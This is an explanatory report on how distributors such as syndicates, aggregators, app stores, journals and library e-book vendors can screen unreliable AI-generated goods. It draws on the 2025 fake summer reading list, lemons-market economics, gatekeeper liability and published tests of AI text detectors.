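# Distributors as Checkpoints for Unreliable AI-Generated Goods

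## What distribution intermediaries are and what they can check

A distribution intermediary, or distributor, is an organization that carries goods from their makers to buyers, readers or users. DistroKid, for example, passes musicians' recordings on to Spotify and other streaming services. Apple's App Store, the publishers of scientific journals and the companies that supply public libraries with e-books are also distributors. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or computer code on request, has made many of these goods very cheap to produce, and distributors now receive them in large numbers. Every distributor is a possible checkpoint, meaning a stage at which somebody can examine goods and refuse, label, demote or remove them, or withhold payment for them. It is unclear how much distributors can detect and how much reason they have to look. Both questions apply to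 a mistake that two American newspapers made in May 2025.

### The summer reading list of May 2025

On Sunday, May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". One article in it recommended fifteen books, ten of which do not exist. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, gave that count in an apology quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist* names all fifteen. The first ten are invented titles credited to ten real novelists, starting with "Tidewater Dreams" by Isabel Allende and including others by Andy Weir, Min Jin Lee and Percival Everett. The last five, including Ian McEwan's "Atonement", are real. The Philadelphia Inquirer had run a 56-page version of the guide three days earlier.

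Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer, put the guide together in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). He told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and had not checked the answers. He knew how to check them, since his day job included editing and proofreading. He freelanced late at night after that job, and had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

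His customer was King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst. It is a syndicate, a company that sells comics, columns and ready-made sections to newspapers. Buscaglia said he sent in his first draft, and King Features apparently accepted it without substantive changes. In a statement reproduced in PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*, the company cited "a strict policy" against using AI to create content and said the freelancer had not disclosed his use of it. So the rule depended on self-declaration, meaning that the producer himself had to say he had used AI. It never became clear who at King Features was supposed to edit the guide, as Bauder (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Fictional fiction*.

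The Sun-Times's circulation department, which was trying to steady the paper's finances, bought the guide. Mariotti's *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ* quotes Bell's apology, in which she concedes that the department never sent the pages to an editor and published them under a Sun-Times banner without mentioning an outside source. She had approved the arrangement soon after taking the job in 2024. Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her reasoning: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, her spokesman, Victor Lim, said the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features, because they came from a newspaper publisher and it assumed that an editor there had read them. The Inquirer had been buying from King Features for more than forty years, and its newsroom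 had no part in the guide either.

Bayne, in *journalism dreams*, says publishers often buy such filler under a clause that forbids any changes. If the "Heat Index" contract had one, a newspaper editor who read the pages could have refused the whole guide but not corrected it.

Looking up the fifteen titles with their authors would have taken a few minutes. Checking the titles alone would not have been enough, because there is a novel called "Migrations", but Charlotte McConaghy wrote it, not Maggie O'Farrell. Other errors in the guide would have taken more work to catch. An article on hammocks quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel wrote to Ellison and learned that he works in the region but runs his own company and had never spoken to Buscaglia.

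Readers ended up doing the checking. On the evening of Monday, May 19, a book blogger who posts as Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list on Instagram and noted that many of the titles were fake, according to the timeline in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. A follower repeated this on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and at 8:44 an executive warned Bell, who thought it was a joke. King Features dropped Buscaglia. The company said in a statement that a "handful" of papers had acquired the guide, but the Associated Press reported it as saying that only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used it. Such accidents have continued, and in July 2026 Tobitt (2026) was still adding to a running list of them in *AI in journalism*.

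### Four kinds of distributor

A syndicate is an old kind of distributor with at most a few hundred suppliers. AI-made songs, apps, papers and e-books are mostly distributed in other ways, which differ in who submits, who pays and who chooses.

| Distributor | Who submits | Who pays the distributor | Who chooses what it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music aggregator (DistroKid) | Musicians, or anyone with an account | The uploader, by a yearly fee | Mostly the uploader, within the rules of the aggregator and the streaming services |
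| App store (Apple's App Store, Google Play) | Software developers | Developers, through fees and a share of sales | The store's reviewers |
| Academic publisher or preprint server (arXiv) | Researchers | Publisher: libraries through subscriptions, or authors and their funders through publication charges. Preprint server: universities, foundations and donors | Publisher: editors, on the advice of other specialists. Preprint server: moderators, who check scope and form |
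| Catalogue vendor (Hoopla, OverDrive) | Publishers, and firms that collect self-published books | Public libraries | The vendor, then either the librarian or the borrower |

Aggregators come closest to open upload, a model in which anyone may submit goods and little is done to them before distribution. DistroKid's *Get your music into all major streaming platforms* offers unlimited songs and albums for $24.99 a year and takes no share of sales, so each additional song costs the customer nothing and earns DistroKid nothing. According to its listing in Apple's store, the company reaches more than 150 streaming services and serves over 4 million artists. Streaming services divide a limited pool of money according to play counts, as McEvoy (2025) explains in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, so when bots play a fake song, the money comes out of other musicians'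 royalties. One reason a distributor may not bother to check songs is that it earns money from the uploaders while other musicians bear the loss.

Apple examines every app before release. Its reviewers install and try the app, normally without the source code, so they can find a crash or a misleading description much more easily than they can find out who or what wrote the app. In scientific publishing, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few peer reviewers, specialists who mostly work unpaid and judge it from the text without repeating the experiment. A preprint server publishes papers before peer review, and its moderators do not vouch for the results.

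Catalogue vendors supply libraries with a ready-made catalogue in one of two ways. OverDrive lets librarians pick the titles they want, while Hoopla's customers took the entire catalogue and paid for whatever their patrons borrowed. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* reports that the only limit a library could set was a ceiling on the price of a loan. In Mid-Hudson Library System's *Hoopla's Junk Content Problem* (2024), librarians complained that there were too many publishers and titles for their own staff to review.

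Selection by a buyer is probably the safer model, but only if the buyer can see what the goods contain. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes how Sondra Eklund, a librarian in Virginia, ordered a children's book about rabbits from a catalogue that showed her only the cover. The book included the claim that rabbits can make their own clothes. Eklund suspects that AI wrote it, and she could not return it because the supplier printed copies to order. Robin Bradford, a librarian in Washington, bought an audiobook through OverDrive and found out after a patron's complaint that its narrator was "Scarlett (synthesized voice)". She then found more than a hundred others with the same narrator already in her library's collection. The Sun-Times was also free to choose what it bought, and it relied on the supplier's name.

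### Five things a distributor can do to an item

A distributor can refuse to carry an item. Hoopla's *Transparency by Design* reports that in January 2026 the company declined nearly 20,000 titles as AI-generated or low-quality and accepted more than 75,000. If those counts do not overlap, it declined about one title in five. Software flags odd page counts, doubtful authors and strange publication patterns, and an analyst then reviews each flagged title. Both counts are the company's own, and the first combines two reasons for refusal, so it does not show how many of the 20,000 titles were low-quality and how many were declined only because they were AI-generated.

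Labelling usually happens at intake too, and it leaves the decision about the item to someone later in the supply chain. Hoopla now lets a library block everything that publishers have tagged as AI-generated. Untagged AI-generated titles get past the block unless Hoopla's own screening catches them, and Hoopla concedes that there is no foolproof way to identify all AI-generated content. AI detectors, which estimate from the finished item how likely it is to be AI-made, miss some AI-made items and flag some human-made ones. Nick Tanzi, a library technology consultant, told American Libraries that a library can hardly apply its own AI policy consistently without disclosure from publishers and vendors.

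Demotion comes later, once the item is on offer. The distributor keeps it available but leaves it out of recommendations and featured lists. Deezer, a French streaming service, has done this since 2025 with tracks it identifies as wholly AI-generated. Only a distributor that guides its users' attention can demote items, so DistroKid, which has no listeners of its own, cannot.

A distributor can also withhold payment when it settles accounts, after people or bots have used the item. McEvoy reports that Deezer pays the full rate for up to 1,000 streams from any one user and a much lower rate beyond that. The rule is aimed at bots, and it applies whether a person or a program made the song. It deters people who upload for money, but not those who upload to spread a message.

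Removal tends to follow a complaint. In February 2025, after press reports, Hoopla told libraries that it had removed some publishers and authors and was removing nearly all book summaries (Hershberger, 2025, *Hoopla Removes Summary Titles, AI-Generated Content*). By June 2026, it had removed more than 220,000 titles, according to Hoopla's *Straight Download Episode 15 Summary* (2026). Removal works well for e-books but badly for print. Both newspapers deleted "Heat Index" from their digital editions, and the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the section, but the printed copies had already reached people's homes.

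### Made by AI, reliable, honest about its maker

Hoopla's count of "AI-generated or low-quality" titles combines three questions that a distributor has to check in different ways. The first is whether AI made the item, which is a question of provenance, the record of who or what made a thing and how. The second is whether the item is reliable, meaning that its facts are true and it works. The third is whether its label is truthful about who or what made it. An item can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

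Even a perfect AI detector would not catch false books written by people. In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, librarians found e-books denying the Holocaust on Hoopla, where they turned up in searches alongside ordinary nonfiction. *Holocaust Denial Materials and Other Fascist Content Removed from Library Ebook Platforms* (Currier, 2022) cites a Library Journal report that libraries could also license one of the titles through OverDrive. Hoopla's chief executive, Jeff Jankowski, wrote that the books had slipped through "both human and system-driven reviews and screening", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Hoopla ebooks public library conspiracy theory*.

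Suppose a developer uses a coding model to write a small app that converts recipe measurements, and every conversion is correct. A store that tests what the app does will accept it, but a store that bans AI-written code will reject it even though it works.

Knowing who or what made a product does not establish its quality either. On September 4, 2026, the Baltimore Sun printed a political cartoon with a caption stating that its editorial staff had produced it with AI tools. In *A.I. "slops" over into political cartooning at The Baltimore Sun*, Shen and Reutter (2026) found its figures generic. Kevin Kallaugher, who is hardly a neutral judge because he is the cartoonist the paper had fired the year before, called it "AI slop".

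Some thrillers from Lukeman Literary Management present the opposite problem. Many of the company's entries at the US Copyright Office exclude AI-generated text from the claim, and one lists the human share of the writing as 60 to 80 percent. Noah Lukeman, the company's head, told American Libraries that only a small portion of its titles had used AI in this way, and cited readers' ratings as proof of quality. Bradford agrees that many patrons enjoy the books but doubts that they know about the AI, since the catalogue gives an ordinary author's name and borrowers have no reason to look up the copyright record.

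All fifteen books in "Heat Index" came from one AI-generated list, and ten of them were invented. An editor who knew AI had generated the list would have had good reason to check it more closely, but would still not have known which ten to remove. The ban at King Features covered only provenance and relied on the writer to report himself. The Sun-Times has since adopted different rules, a spokesman told Ragan. Licensed content must state its source, must not appear to be the newsroom's own work, and must be reviewed by a standards team and the paper's editors. None of these rules requires anyone to determine whether AI wrote the content.

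## Economic theory of when an intermediary will filter

The Chicago Sun-Times bought its summer guide without checking its contents, much as someone might buy a used car from a stranger. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) explained what happens to a market when everyone has to buy this way. An owner who has driven a car for a year knows its faults, but a buyer knows only what used cars are like on average, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

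When buyers can't see quality, a market can shrink until nothing sells. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay only 0.75 for it. At every other positive price, buyers are also willing to pay less than the price, so nobody trades. If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would change hands, for an average gain of half a unit per car.

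A merchant who can recognize a good car and whom buyers trust can collect some of that gain. The owner of a car of quality 1 will accept anything above 1, and an informed buyer will pay up to 1.5, so the merchant can keep as much as 0.5 for telling the car apart from the lemons. Akerlof listed other arrangements that serve a similar purpose, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and licences for doctors. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can punish its owner by buying less in future.

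A dealer can keep a market from collapsing by turning away only the worst cars, without grading the rest. In the model of *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026), a market with no minimum quality escapes collapse only if buyers will pay more than twice the average quality. With any minimum above zero, they need to pay only slightly more than the average. Akerlof's buyers pay one and a half times the average, so a minimum would be enough. If a dealer turned away every car with a quality below 0.5, the worst quarter, then cars with a quality of up to 1.5 would sell at a price of 1.5, and half of all cars would be sold instead of none. This is encouraging for a distributor of books or songs, because it is easier to spot the worst items, such as a book claiming that rabbits make clothes, than to rank the rest.

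AI makes the problem worse. The bad cars in the example already exist, but somebody can use AI to produce a bad e-book in an afternoon to sell at the price of a good one. Honest authors have higher costs, so they give up first.

A merchant's good name does not guarantee honest sorting either. *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) asks whether certifiers profit from being accurate, as is generally assumed. The auditors and analysts who vouched for Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had reputations to protect. According to *Understanding Enron*, such professionals came to have less to lose and more to gain from going along with misbehaving managers during the 1990s, and more companies had to correct their published earnings.

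### When checking pays

A distributor that considers checking an item has to compare the loss it might avoid with the cost of the check and of the mistakes the check will make. Checking pays when

p·d·h > c + (1 − p)·f·m

On the left, p is the base rate, the share of submitted items that are bad, and d is the detection rate, the share of those bad items that the check catches. The distributor's own loss on each bad item it carries, through refunds, complaints, lost customers or fines, is h. The product pdh is the average loss that one check prevents.

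On the right, c is the cost of the check, and the rest is the average cost of refusing good items by mistake. The share of good items is 1 − p, the false positive rate f is the share of those that the check wrongly flags, and m is the profit margin the distributor loses on each good item it refuses.

Suppose that one item in ten is bad (p = 0.1), that the check catches 90 percent of bad items (d = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones (f = 0.01), that a check costs $0.50, and that a good item brings in $5. The right-hand side is $0.50 + 0.9 × 0.01 × $5, or $0.545. If a bad item costs the distributor $10, a check prevents an average loss of $0.90 and is worth making. If a bad item costs it $5, a check prevents an average loss of only $0.45 and is not worth making. The break-even loss per bad item is $6.06, but this figure is sensitive to the other numbers.

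| Change to the example | Loss per bad item above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| None | $6.06 |
| One item in a hundred is bad | $61.06 |
| Half of all items are bad | $1.17 |
| The check catches only half of the bad items | $10.90 |
| A check costs one cent | $0.61 |
| A wrongly refused customer leaves, taking $25 with them | $8.06 |

When a larger share of items is bad, each check is more worthwhile because it is more likely to find something. Cheaper software also helps, but once a check costs only a cent, wrongly refused items account for more than four fifths of the remaining cost, so the false positive rate matters more than the software's price. These rates also have to measure the right fault. If "bad" means unreliable, flagging the working recipe converter is a false positive, even though AI wrote it. Tests of AI detectors and human reviewers have found that detection rates vary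 widely.

The condition includes only the distributor's own loss. Suppose a fraudulent song costs the aggregator nothing and costs other musicians $1,000. Then h is zero, so the left-hand side is zero and the aggregator has no financial reason to check, even though a check that costs about 55 cents would prevent an average of $90 of harm to the musicians. The aggregator would still have no financial reason to check if the musicians lost $1 million.

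Sometimes h is negative because a bad item brings in more than it costs the distributor, and then even a free and perfect check would reduce the distributor's profit. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that platforms earn money from bad actors directly when a seller of dangerous goods pays a commission, and indirectly when a provocative post keeps other users on the site. A distributor has some reason to protect its own customers, who may leave, but no such reason to protect people who never deal with it.

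### Kraakman's conditions for liability

The law can raise h by making the distributor pay. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to rules that penalize private parties who could have disrupted another's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A typical case is an accountant who signs off a client's false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions Kraakman set for such rules. Distributors of AI-made goods meet only some of them.

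The misconduct has to be serious, and feasible penalties must be unable to deter it. Streaming fraud is misconduct, and so is selling a mushroom guide that describes a poisonous species as edible, but publishing a dull AI-written novel is not. Whether penalties can deter the culprit depends on the trade. A scientist who submits an invented experiment has a reputation, a job and a career to lose, whereas an uploader with a throwaway account has almost nothing.

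Private incentives to act as gatekeeper must also be missing or inadequate. An aggregator's incentives are inadequate because its own loss h is close to zero. Hoopla's are stronger because the libraries that pay it can see whose catalogue they are buying.

Kraakman's next condition is that the gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer has other outlets. A developer whom Apple rejects has few other ways to reach iPhone users, but a musician whom DistroKid rejects can open an account with another aggregator the same day. The distributors with the weakest incentives to check therefore tend to be the easiest to avoid, which limits what liability could achieve where it seems most needed. A law that covered all aggregators would work better than a lawsuit against one.

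The last condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Checking whether a recommended book exists takes little effort, but verifying that an experiment took place can cost more than the journal earns from the paper. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor them. Lawyers and accountants can be chaperones. Zittrain doubts that online intermediaries can, since they would have to assess the truth of everything that passes through their systems. A distributor with millions of suppliers can at best be a bouncer, while a journal editor with a few hundred manuscripts a year comes closer to a chaperone.

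Goods often pass through several hands, which weakens the case for relying on any one gatekeeper. Tuch (2016), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that large business deals involve several gatekeepers at once, which fragments gatekeeping. The summer guide got past both King Features and the Sun-Times in this way, since each relied on somebody upstream.

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional approach treats the people whom a gatekeeper filters as sources of misconduct and gives little attention to their rights, including freedom of expression. Laidlaw also observes that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct they could prevent. Aggregators are an exception, because they collect fees from fraudsters as well as everyone else.

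### Asking producers to declare their use of AI

A distributor can require producers to declare AI-made items instead of searching for them itself. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice for a platform that shares revenue with its creators, such as YouTube or Facebook. Without a disclosure rule, the platform uses software to find and label AI-made items. With the rule, creators must label their own, and the platform penalizes those whom the software catches hiding them.

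Each creator makes one item. A human-made item has a quality of 1. An AI-made item costs less to make and has a quality of *v*, which can be higher or lower than 1. Revenue is proportional to the quality viewers perceive. Once viewers see an AI label, they credit the item with only a fraction, *a*, of its quality. This fraction varies by creator, from close to 0 where audiences care deeply about authenticity to close to 1 where they do not mind AI. Viewers mark an item down further if its maker hid the use of AI and the software detected it.

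Wu and colleagues draw their charts for a platform that takes 30 percent of revenue and has detection software that is right 60 percent of the time. They assume that making an item by hand costs half the revenue it brings in, and that creators exposed for hiding AI use lose a further fifth of viewers' credit. If AI matches human quality (v = 1) at half the cost and there is no penalty for hiding its use, the model's formulas sort creators by an audience parameter, a. Those with a below about 0.51 work by hand, those between 0.51 and 0.77 use AI and hide it, and those above 0.77 use AI and disclose it. A penalty of about 11 percent of a human-made item's revenue is enough to stop the hiding. Creators with a below 0.64 then work by hand, and the rest disclose their AI use.

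The platform earns almost 5 percent more under this rule than with software alone, because some creators whose audiences dislike AI go back to working by hand, and viewers give handmade items full credit.

With the same numbers, the rule raises the platform's profit when v is between about 0.64 and 1.36. If AI cut production costs by only a tenth, the range would narrow to between about 0.93 and 1.07.

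Above the range, disclosure backfires because it makes viewers value work less even though it is better than the human alternative. At v = 2, every creator uses AI, and the platform's best penalty is zero. Even with that penalty, the platform earns about 7 percent less than it would without the disclosure rule.

Wu and colleagues write that the platform again does better without disclosure below the range, because the rule discourages AI use without a matching gain in engagement, but their formulas support a weaker claim. When v is below 0.64, AI is so poor that no creator uses it, and the platform earns the same under either policy. Once any creator uses AI of less than human quality, the formulas favour disclosure. Their quality result is consistent with this, since the rule raises the total quality of what the platform carries when AI is worse than human work and lowers it when AI is better.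 The case against making producers declare poor AI work is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

Mandatory disclosure always reduces both the number of unlabelled AI-made items and the combined profit of the creators. Under this rule, better detection software never raises the platform's profit. Once AI-made items are good enough, it lowers that profit, because it exposes creators whose work was bringing in money. Platforms in the model therefore have no profit motive to get better at detecting violations.

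These conclusions rest on assumptions that favour the platform or simplify its choice:

- Detection costs the platform nothing, and the software is equally accurate for human and AI work.
- A human creator whom the software wrongly flags can clear the matter through a free appeal, so false positives do no damage.
- AI produces the same quality for every creator, and a varies evenly between 0 and 1.
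- Engagement rises with quality, which rules out a false but popular item.
- The platform can always collect its penalty, and creators have no rival platform to move to.

The appeal assumption matters a great deal because wrongly refused items can be the largest cost in the filtering condition. The engagement assumption leaves out much of what makes AI-made goods a problem, since a confidently written health book with invented facts may sell very well.

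The model is more realistic about honest creators, who lose credit with viewers but face no penalty from the platform. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that YouTube does not limit the reach or earnings of items that carry a disclosure, and that Spotify does not demote music for responsibly disclosing AI use. But someone who hears a song in a playlist may never see its label, in which case a is effectively 1 and disclosure changes nothing. The model also does not describe an aggregator that charges a flat fee, because that aggregator's income does not depend on engagement.

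Declaring that AI was involved also does not solve the lemons problem that Akerlof described, because it discloses a good's origin but not its quality. The theory behind *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment in which people choose among good and bad AI systems, predicts that full disclosure of quality ends the problem because users can then choose according to true quality.

### Charging the producer or the distributor

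Economists who study liability usually want to place the cost of harm on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. On that principle, the producer should pay. Spier and Van Loo give the example of someone considering uploading a deepfake sex video, who can refrain at no cost, while the platform has to pay for staff or software to find the video. The producer also knows what it did. Marco Buscaglia knew he had not checked the reading list, but King Features could have learned this only by asking him or checking the list itself.

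As Spier and Van Loo argue, bad actors online often escape liability. They can be hard to identify, and many have too little money to pay for the harm they do. An unenforceable duty does not deter them, so the distributor becomes the party within the law's reach that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It has an address and money, it handles every item, and it can refuse payment. Automated checks may cost it little. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99 percent of them automated, in an area where American law does expose platforms to liability. But copyright software compares an upload with a known original, and a distributor looking for false claims has no such original.

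The main objection to holding distributors liable is that they will refuse too many goods. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) argues that the threat of liability or gatekeeping duties makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's material.

A distributor may use a check that does more harm than it prevents, because m in the filtering condition covers only the distributor's own lost margin and not the losses of makers it wrongly refuses. Suppose one item in ten is bad, the law charges the distributor $1,000 for every bad item it carries, and the only available check catches 90 percent of bad items but also wrongly refuses half of all good ones. The distributor would use the check, because checking an item would save it an average of $90 and cost it $2.75. If each wrongly refused maker lost $300, the check would do an average of $135 of damage per item examined to prevent $90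 of harm.

Spier and Van Loo accept that liability can have such effects, but they would account for them when setting damages and the standard of liability rather than grant immunity. Under strict liability, a distributor pays for harm however careful it was, whereas under a fault-based standard it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has less reason to turn away every doubtful item. The fault-based standard seems better for distributors with very large catalogues, provided that a court or regulator can say what a reasonable check is.

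Whether the duty should fall on the producer or the distributor depends mostly on whether anyone can find the producer and make it pay. This is usually possible for a scientific paper or an app from an established company, so the producer should carry most of the duty in those cases. For anonymous uploads, the distributor is the more practical target. It can pass some of the cost back to uploaders by verifying their identities, or by holding their first earnings for a few months so that they have something to forfeit.

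### Rivals with lower standards

A distributor that checks carefully has to compete with others that do not. *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs* (O'Grady and Scott Morton, 2025) treats safety as a variable cost, which grows with the amount of business, and notes that the United States has no digital regulator to set minimum standards. For an aggregator, this cost can exceed income. At $0.50 a song, checking 100 songs from a customer who pays $24.99 a year would cost $50. A laxer rival could charge the same fee and spend less on checks.

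Some customers will pay for strict screening if they can see it. Libraries know they are buying from Hoopla, and iPhone users know their apps come from Apple, so either company can profit from a reputation for screening, as Akerlof's merchant does. Spotify listeners do not normally know which aggregator delivered a song, so they cannot tell a strict aggregator from a lax one. The strict aggregator therefore cannot charge more for its care, and the lemons problem appears again among the distributors.

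Strict checking also becomes less worthwhile as it succeeds, because uploaders of bad items move to the laxer rival and the share of bad items at the strict distributor falls. With the numbers in the worked example and a loss of $10 per bad item, checking costs more than it saves once fewer than about 6 percent of submissions are bad. A distributor that considered only its own costs would then check less strictly, and those uploaders could return. The share of bad items rises at the rival, but checking still costs the rival more than it saves if other people bear the harm.

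A company further down the chain can break this cycle by imposing one standard on all its suppliers. A streaming service, for example, could refuse deliveries from aggregators that do not check songs. A larger company keeps more of the benefit of a clean catalogue, so it has a stronger reason to pay for checks. Akerlof expected the private institutions that solve quality problems to be large for similar reasons, and warned that concentrated power has ill effects. If the largest streaming service wrongly refuses a musician, the musician loses much of the audience, whereas a musician refused by a small aggregator can go to another.

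## Tests of AI detectors and human reviewers

The filtering condition depends on a detection rate and a false positive rate. Researchers have measured both for AI detectors, with "bad" meaning only "AI-made". The best text detectors now wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a thousand in most tests, and catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a plain request. They do much worse on some models newer than the detector, and on work that a person and an AI made together. There is less evidence on music detectors, and much of what appeared in the autumn of 2026 consists of complaints.

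### How a text detector works

Developers train an AI detector on text that people wrote, usually before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and text that chatbots wrote on similar subjects. A program called a classifier scores each text between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers whenever the score is wrong. After enough examples, AI text tends to score high and human text low, including text that wasn't used in training.

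Pangram, whose detector appears in most recent tests, repeats this process by finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, adding more examples of that kind and training it again. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, GPTZero instead relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies across the text. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so consistently predictable prose looks more like theirs.

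The software then compares the score with a threshold and returns a label, such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". For long texts, Pangram scores each segment separately before assigning an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that a result such as "60 percent AI" is a detector output, and that nobody has independently established that a machine wrote 60 percent of the text.

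Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as AI-generated reduces false flags on human writing but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this for Originality.ai in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Moving its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the share of human passages wrongly flagged from 0.27 to 0.11 percent but raised the share of Claude Opus 4 passages missed from 30 to 42 percent.

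A newer, cheaper method is to ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's Claude whether it was AI-generated and was widely mocked for doing so. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that this method became workable only a few months later.

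### Controlled tests on text

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and restaurant reviews. They had four chatbot models write a counterpart to each, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and a free one. The free detector, trained on output from the older model GPT-2, wrongly flagged 95 percent of the human passages as AI-written at the middle threshold. The commercial detectors did far better, and later tests have mostly found the same. Two University of Chicago bodies and a Google research program funded Jabarian, and the paper lists no conflicts of interest.

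| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, middle threshold | Pangram | 0% of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the AI model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% from a plain request, 10% when imitating an author |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% and 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 0.3% and 18% |
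| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, a chatbot model | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

Originality.ai's false positive rate was 0.1 percent in Jabarian and Imas's test and 4 percent in Epoch AI's. Sixteen of its 19 errors in Epoch AI's test were in fiction, where it wrongly flagged about one passage in ten. Jabarian and Imas used novels from before 2000, while Epoch AI used published short-story writers with a substantial body of work from before 2022. The software versions also differed, so it is hard to know which difference mattered, but a distributor of new fiction should probably give more weight to Epoch AI's result.

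Who runs the test matters too. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram reported an overall accuracy of 99 percent for its own detector and a false positive rate of 9.24 percent for Originality.ai. Independent researchers have since largely confirmed Pangram's high accuracy, but none of the tests in the table found such a high false positive rate for Originality.ai.

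Desai and colleagues include an employee of Pangram and one of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and both companies' products were tested. Their finding that a general chatbot matches Pangram is more believable because Pangram would hardly have wanted it. At list price, Pangram 4.1 cost $376 per thousand documents averaging about 750 words, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27. At Pangram's rate of five cents per hundred words, checking an 80,000-word novel would cost $40, but a book distributor would more likely check a thousand-word sample for 50 cents.

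A detector that flags none of *n* human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95 percent bound), so a small test with no errors is weak evidence of a very low rate. The bound is 0.6 percent for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03 percent for the 9,687 texts of Desai and colleagues. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made an error on 200 human texts, which gives a bound of 1.5 percent. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period chosen to contain little or no AI writing.

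The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, tested AI detectors only on human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognized the human texts, while some other tools got all of them wrong. It cautions that a detector can do well on this test and still miss plenty of AI writing, since a program that labelled everything "human" would have passed.

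### New models and other languages

An AI detector can be trained only on text from models that already exist. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how much this matters for science. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a leading journal had published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts.

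Across model versions, a detector trained on the version being tested caught a median of 99.9 percent of that version's rewrites. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85 percent for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, but it caught only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for the newest Meta model. The vocabulary of both models had moved unusually far from that of their predecessors.

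Retraining helps, but the researchers could not eliminate both missed rewrites and false flags. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts, because each detector made some errors that the others did not. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Version 3.3.2 of Pangram's commercial detector flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed most of the newest model's rewrites.

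Detecting a rewritten abstract is harder than detecting a chatbot's essay, because the abstract keeps the author's content and much of its structure. Rewriting generally lowers detection rates, sharply for some detectors and slightly for others. AI-generated scientific prose is also hard to detect. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular scientists, the three detectors missed between 24 and 29 percent of the passages, compared with 1 to 5 percent for fiction. Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated and recommended routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks.

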